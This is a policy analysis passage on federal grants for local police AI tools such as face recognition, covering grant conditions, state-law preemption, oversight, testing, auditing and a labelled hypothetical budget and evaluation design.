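These requirements do not bind a sheriff who buys software with a federal grant. The memorandum covers AI developed, used or acquired by federal agencies or on their behalf, and under a footnote it "governs only agencies' own use of AI." On a plain reading, ICE's face-matching app for deputized officers falls under the rules because those officers act for ICE, but a similar app that a police department buys from a company does not. A federal agency could write the same requirements into its grants, but the memorandum does not direct it to.

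Grant recipients follow the terms of each grant instead, and those terms vary a good deal by product. The Bureau of Justice Assistance sets these conditions on Byrne JAG money:

| Purchase | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Body armor | The model has passed federal tests, and the department requires officers to wear it |
| Drones | Approval before purchase, a model from a cleared list, and policies on privacy and cybersecurity |
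| Genetic genealogy (finding suspects through relatives' DNA) | A report on each use, including the laboratory, the cost and whether it led to an arrest |
| Face recognition | Policies that protect privacy and civil rights, which the Justice Department can ask to see |

Face recognition has the lightest conditions of the four. The department needs no approval and does not have to choose a tested product or report what the searches led to. One reason may be that a bad face match mostly harms people outside the department, whereas a bad vest endangers the officer wearing it, which gives police a strong incentive to demand tests.

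DHS, the other main funder, has had trouble checking its own tools. GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) examined Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service, which employ about 98 percent of the department's law enforcement officers. The three agencies used more than 20 types of detection and monitoring technology in fiscal 2023. DHS was writing policies and setting up a test bed to look for bias in AI, and GAO considered it too soon to judge the results. DHS required no bias assessment for tools without AI. Officials in its civil rights office said they did not know every technology in use, and that the office had not done a full civil rights impact assessment in a decade.

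In June 2025, DHS asked GAO to close two recommendations on bias because DHS had sent layoff notices to its civil rights office. GAO refused because the law still provides for an officer to do that work. It lists all five of the report's recommendations as open. A program that relied on DHS to test AI for local police would first need to pay for new testing staff.

The GAO report also shows how quickly stated limits can become outdated. In 2024, DHS officials said the department did not use face recognition to scan the general public. By 2025, immigration agents were photographing people on the street with Mobile Fortify.

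#### Federal money and state AI laws

States could fill these gaps with their own laws, but federal policy now discourages some state AI laws. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order President Trump signed in December, directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers onerous. As far as federal law allows, states with such laws are to lose access to leftover money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which subsidizes internet connections. The order also directed agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no such law or that promise not to enforce theirs during the grant. That condition could affect the body camera program, which awards discretionary grants, but it does not appear to cover Byrne JAG, which distributes money by formula.

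Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Bullock thinks the order's threat to funding is the part most likely to change what states do, since more than $21 billion of BEAD money may be at stake. California and New York can afford to go without it, but small states with large rural populations may not.

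The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish the conditions. More than six months later, about $20 billion was still on hold and the official in charge was promising guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Critics also dispute the legality of the changes that created this pool of money, according to Lawfare.

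States have reacted differently. Colorado has repealed the law against "algorithmic discrimination" that the order singled out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states have continued to regulate AI. California was bolder about a different broadband condition, accepting $1.4 billion in November while saying it would stand behind its net neutrality laws, which the program forbids (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The federal response will show how far such conditions bind a state once it has signed.

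The order calls for a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not those on a state's own purchase and use of AI, which leaves some room for state rules on police AI. However, the exception applies only to that proposed law. Bullock makes this point about a similar exception for child safety, and it applies here too. A state that required bias tests for police software could, in principle, end up on the Commerce Department's list. A federal program that left safeguards to the states might then penalize the states that wrote them, so it would be safer for Congress to put the safeguards in the law that creates the program.

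### Money, a license or access

Giving agencies money lets each one choose a tool that fits its records and problems, and it keeps vendors competing. It also produces hundreds of separate contracts with different prices, logs and terms. The Justice Department could not say which police departments had bought predictive software with its grants. A software subscription is generally not equipment, so the inventory taken every two years of property bought with grants would not include it.

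With a license, the federal government signs one contract and gives agencies accounts. It can bargain for a lower price, test the product once, and require the same log from every user. The main risks are that one vendor's mistake reaches every agency and that after a few years no agency can afford to switch. The federal AI rules recommend contract terms that guard against this lock-in and stop vendors from using government data to improve their products without permission. Approving two vendors would cost more in testing but would give agencies an alternative.

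Access to a federal system is the cheapest choice for a small department, which needs little more than phones and training. The federal agency can see every search and cut off any user. But it also gains thousands of officers who add to its database, and the town council may have no say, because the town hasn't bought anything. Access makes most sense when the federal government already holds the records for a good reason, as with the FBI's index of stolen cars and missing people.

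For tools that can lead to an arrest or the loss of benefits, a license looks like the best of the three, mainly because an outsider can audit a shared log. Money is fine for software that transcribes meetings or schedules road repairs, where a mistake is annoying but easy to fix.

### Which agencies qualify

Competitive grants favor departments that can write a good application, which tend to be large and well funded. Formula grants reach every agency but spread the money thinly and include agencies with no plan for using AI. Strict entry requirements, such as a written policy and a trained supervisor, protect residents, but a force of eight officers may not have anyone free to meet them. If the program only demands more paperwork, the useful tools will go to rich cities and not to poor counties.

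The program could reserve places for small agencies and do most of the paperwork for them. Byrne JAG already cuts some paperwork by letting recipients of less than $25,000 report once a year instead of twice. Federal staff could write a model policy, and a state office could train supervisors for 20 towns at once.

Many small departments do not need their own AI tools. A state crime laboratory could employ a few trained analysts to run face searches for any town that sends a case number and a photograph. This would be slower than searching from a patrol car, but it would cut training costs and limit access to a few people. It would also avoid the unaudited searching that Pinellas County's system allowed.

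Program staff should also telephone each applicant. GAO invented a police agency, and LESO approved it without a conversation. A fake account on a face recognition system could do more harm than fraudulently obtained night-vision goggles. A department may not notice a stolen password as it would a stolen truck, so each officer should have a separate account that closes when the officer leaves.

### Who must approve

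A police chief can decide fastest and probably knows best whether the tool would help, but has the least reason to count the harm to residents. One elected official's signature, which is enough for the 1033 program, takes little time but can be given without anyone else knowing. A public vote takes weeks and, by design, gives opponents a chance to object.

Whether a tool requires a vote should depend on what it does rather than its price, because a free or shared system costs almost nothing. The federal definition of high-impact AI could trigger the vote, but an agency can get around it by arguing that the software only suggested a name and an officer's judgment was the principal basis for the decision. California lists types of equipment, which is cruder but harder to evade. A program could require a vote for any tool that identifies people, tracks their movements, scores them or helps decide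 whether they get benefits, and leave other tools to the agency head.

Agencies should also need new council approval when a product gains a capability or when they share its records with a new group of agencies, but not for security fixes. Approval lagged behind a new capability when ICE cleared a face-matching app for officers under existing 287(g) agreements.

Small-town councils can judge a one-page summary of a system's permitted uses, its error rate in tests, the outside agencies that can search the records and the yearly cost after the grant ends, even though they will object that they cannot judge software. San Diego's council received less information than that about its homeland security grants.

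### Testing before use

Federal, state and local agencies could sensibly divide the work of testing and buying AI as they do for body armor. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) runs a testing program and publishes a list of models that passed, and JAG recipients buy from the list, so even a ten-officer department doesn't have to test vests itself.

Central testing matters even more for software because serious errors can be rare. If a department tests a system on 200 photographs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent. This estimate uses a rule of thumb that puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of tests. It would take about 3,000 tests without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A small agency is unlikely to run that many tests, but one laboratory could run them for all agencies.

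The laboratory should report results separately by race, sex and age, since a good average can hide a bad result for one group. GAO cites a National Academies report that found face recognition still performs worse for some groups. All six people known at the time to have been wrongfully arrested because of the technology were Black.

Unlike a vest, which works about the same in every town, software varies in accuracy with the local cameras, the size of the database and how close a match the agency demands. Each agency therefore also needs to run a short trial on old cases whose answers it knows. The federal rules describe how to do this without access to a vendor's code, by sending queries to the system and checking the results. A local trial can catch gross failures, such as software that cannot read the county's older mug shots.

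The vendor should have to announce any update that could change results, and the laboratory should repeat its tests before agencies switch. This will sometimes slow improvements, so a program could let vendors release a new version to a few volunteer agencies while the others wait for the tests.

### Permitted uses

A short list of permitted uses keeps the tool's use close to what the laboratory tested and the council approved. Without one, a system for finding murder suspects can easily become a way to check the identity of everyone at a protest, just as trucks meant for responding to terrorist attacks turned up at festivals. But nobody can foresee every good use. A department that may search only for violent suspects, for example, could not use the system to identify a confused elderly man.

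A broad permission with a few bans avoids that problem but puts the burden on residents to notice abuses. A middle course is a short list of permitted uses that can be expanded quickly. The agency head approves an emergency use at once, and the council confirms or rejects it at its next meeting.

Software can enforce part of this by refusing searches without a case number, limiting how many searches an officer runs in a day, and blocking other states' access unless the council has approved it. But it cannot verify that a search relates to the case entered. An officer who wants to look up a former girlfriend can enter the case number of a real burglary, so someone still has to compare a sample of searches with the case files.

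### Logs, audits and error reports

A useful log would record who searched, when, for which case and with which software version, as well as what the search returned and what the officer did next. Police departments most often lack the last item, and without it an auditor can count searches but cannot tell whether any of them helped.

Federal agencies may use an independent reviewer from their own staff. That will not work for an eight-person police force, where everyone reports to the same chief, and it offers limited assurance even in a large one. A state auditor or a firm paid by the program would be more independent. Auditing is also cheaper than inspecting rifles, since an auditor with access to the logs can sample 300 agencies without visiting them.

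Logs also create risks because they contain the names of victims and informants, and a complete record of whom the police looked for would be valuable to a hacker or another government. After a short time, the program could delete photographs of people who turned out to be uninvolved and keep the rest of each entry for the auditors.

An agency should report errors separately and quickly, at least when the software contributed to a wrongful stop, arrest or loss of benefits. Every agency using the same version has the same fault, so a report from one town can protect people in others. The agency should also notify the person affected and, in any prosecution, the defense lawyer. If the software was used to search for a suspect, the lawyer should also see any other candidates it returned.

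Police departments have an obvious reason not to report errors. When a report is late, JAG freezes the recipient's account until it arrives, and the same penalty would suit missing error reports. The program should not cut a department's funds simply because it reported many errors, since the departments that report honestly would lose money first.

### Evaluation and an end date

NIJ is already paying for some research. *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes* (2026) offered three awards of up to $2.5 million each for studies of AI's benefits and limitations in policing, courts and corrections. Such studies usually begin after agencies have chosen their tools, so researchers must then find a comparison group, as they did with the 1033 program. An evaluator who joins before the first delivery can plan a comparison group from the start.

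A grant's end date usually applies only to the money, so a city can keep using the tool if it can pay for it. To make sure someone reviews the results, a program can also end permission to use the tool, closing the account unless the city council votes to renew it after seeing the logs, error reports and cost. Agencies may be reluctant to train staff on a tool they could lose in three years, and vendors may charge more for short contracts. Holding the renewal vote six months before the deadline would give agencies and vendors time to plan.

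### An invented program with real arithmetic

Suppose Congress provides $60 million to support 300 local agencies for three years each, or $200,000 per agency. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Per agency | All 300 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Setup and training | $30,000 | $9 million |
| License, storage and support, $50,000 a year | $150,000 | $45 million |
| Outside audits and evaluation | $20,000 | $6 million |
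| Total | $200,000 | $60 million |

Audits and evaluation would take 10 percent of the budget. Without them, each agency would need only $180,000, and the same money would cover 333 agencies instead of 300. At $6,000 per review, two outside reviews of every agency would cost $3.6 million. The remaining $2.4 million, close to the most that NIJ offered for one study, would go to an evaluation.

Keeping the tool after the grant ends costs an agency $50,000 a year, plus about $4,000 if the audits continue. The $54,000 total would be 3.6 percent of a small-town agency's $1.5 million budget and less than 0.2 percent of a city agency's $30 million budget. Small agencies are therefore the most likely to drop the tool, or to keep it without the audits. The program could include the audit fee in the license price so that no agency can buy the tool without the audits.

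A tapering grant would bring that decision forward. If the federal government paid for the whole license in the first year, two-thirds in the second and one-third in the third, each agency would cost $150,000 and the program could reach 400 agencies. Each council would have to find about $16,700 in the second year and $33,300 in the third. A refusal could mean that the tool was worth less than that to the council or that the town was too poor to pay, so the program would need to exempt poor towns to distinguish the two.

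#### People wrongly flagged

Suppose the agencies together run 100,000 face searches a year, about one a day each, and the software identifies the wrong person in 1 of every 1,000 searches. It would then wrongly flag 100 people a year.

An officer who gets a match needs to know how often matches are wrong. Suppose software with an error rate of 0.1 percent produces 100 wrong matches a year. If 5,000 searches find the right person, 100 of the 5,100 matches are wrong, or about 2 percent. If officers mostly scan passersby and only 500 searches find someone they are looking for, 100 of the 600 matches are wrong, or one in six. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a 0.1 percent error rate to a department where one match in six is wrong.

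By the same arithmetic, an auditor would find more wrong matches by sampling matches than by sampling all searches. An auditor who checks 1,000 searches at random should expect to find one wrong match, and has a 37 percent chance of finding none (0.999 to the power of 1,000). An auditor who checks 500 of the 5,100 matches should expect to find about ten. The auditor would also have to submit some photographs with known answers, because checking matches cannot reveal searches that missed someone in the database.

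#### A lottery for early places

Training 300 agencies at once would be difficult, so half could start a year later. If the program chooses the first 150 by lottery, the other 150 become a fair comparison group for that year, and all 300 still get a place.

Suppose agencies solve 20 percent of their robberies on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between agencies. With 150 agencies in each group, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/150), or about 1.2 points. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of about 3.2 points, to just over 23 percent. It would probably miss a rise of one point. Comparing each agency with its own past would help detect smaller rises, and so would drawing lots separately among large and small agencies.

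Wrongful arrests would be too rare to show up as a difference between the lottery's two groups, because a hundred wrong matches spread over 300 agencies would lead to few arrests. The program would have to count wrongful arrests directly from the logs and error reports.

Agencies still waiting for the tool might also use it, or something like it. A detective could ask a friend in the next town to run a search, or the town could buy a similar product with its own money. Drawing lots by county would reduce the borrowing but make the estimate less precise, because towns in the same county tend to resemble one another. The waiting agencies would also have to report any similar tool they use.

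Results could be ready about 18 months after the first delivery. The agencies that received the tool first would then have another 18 months of federal money, so their councils would know whether it had helped solve more robberies before they had to vote on paying for it.
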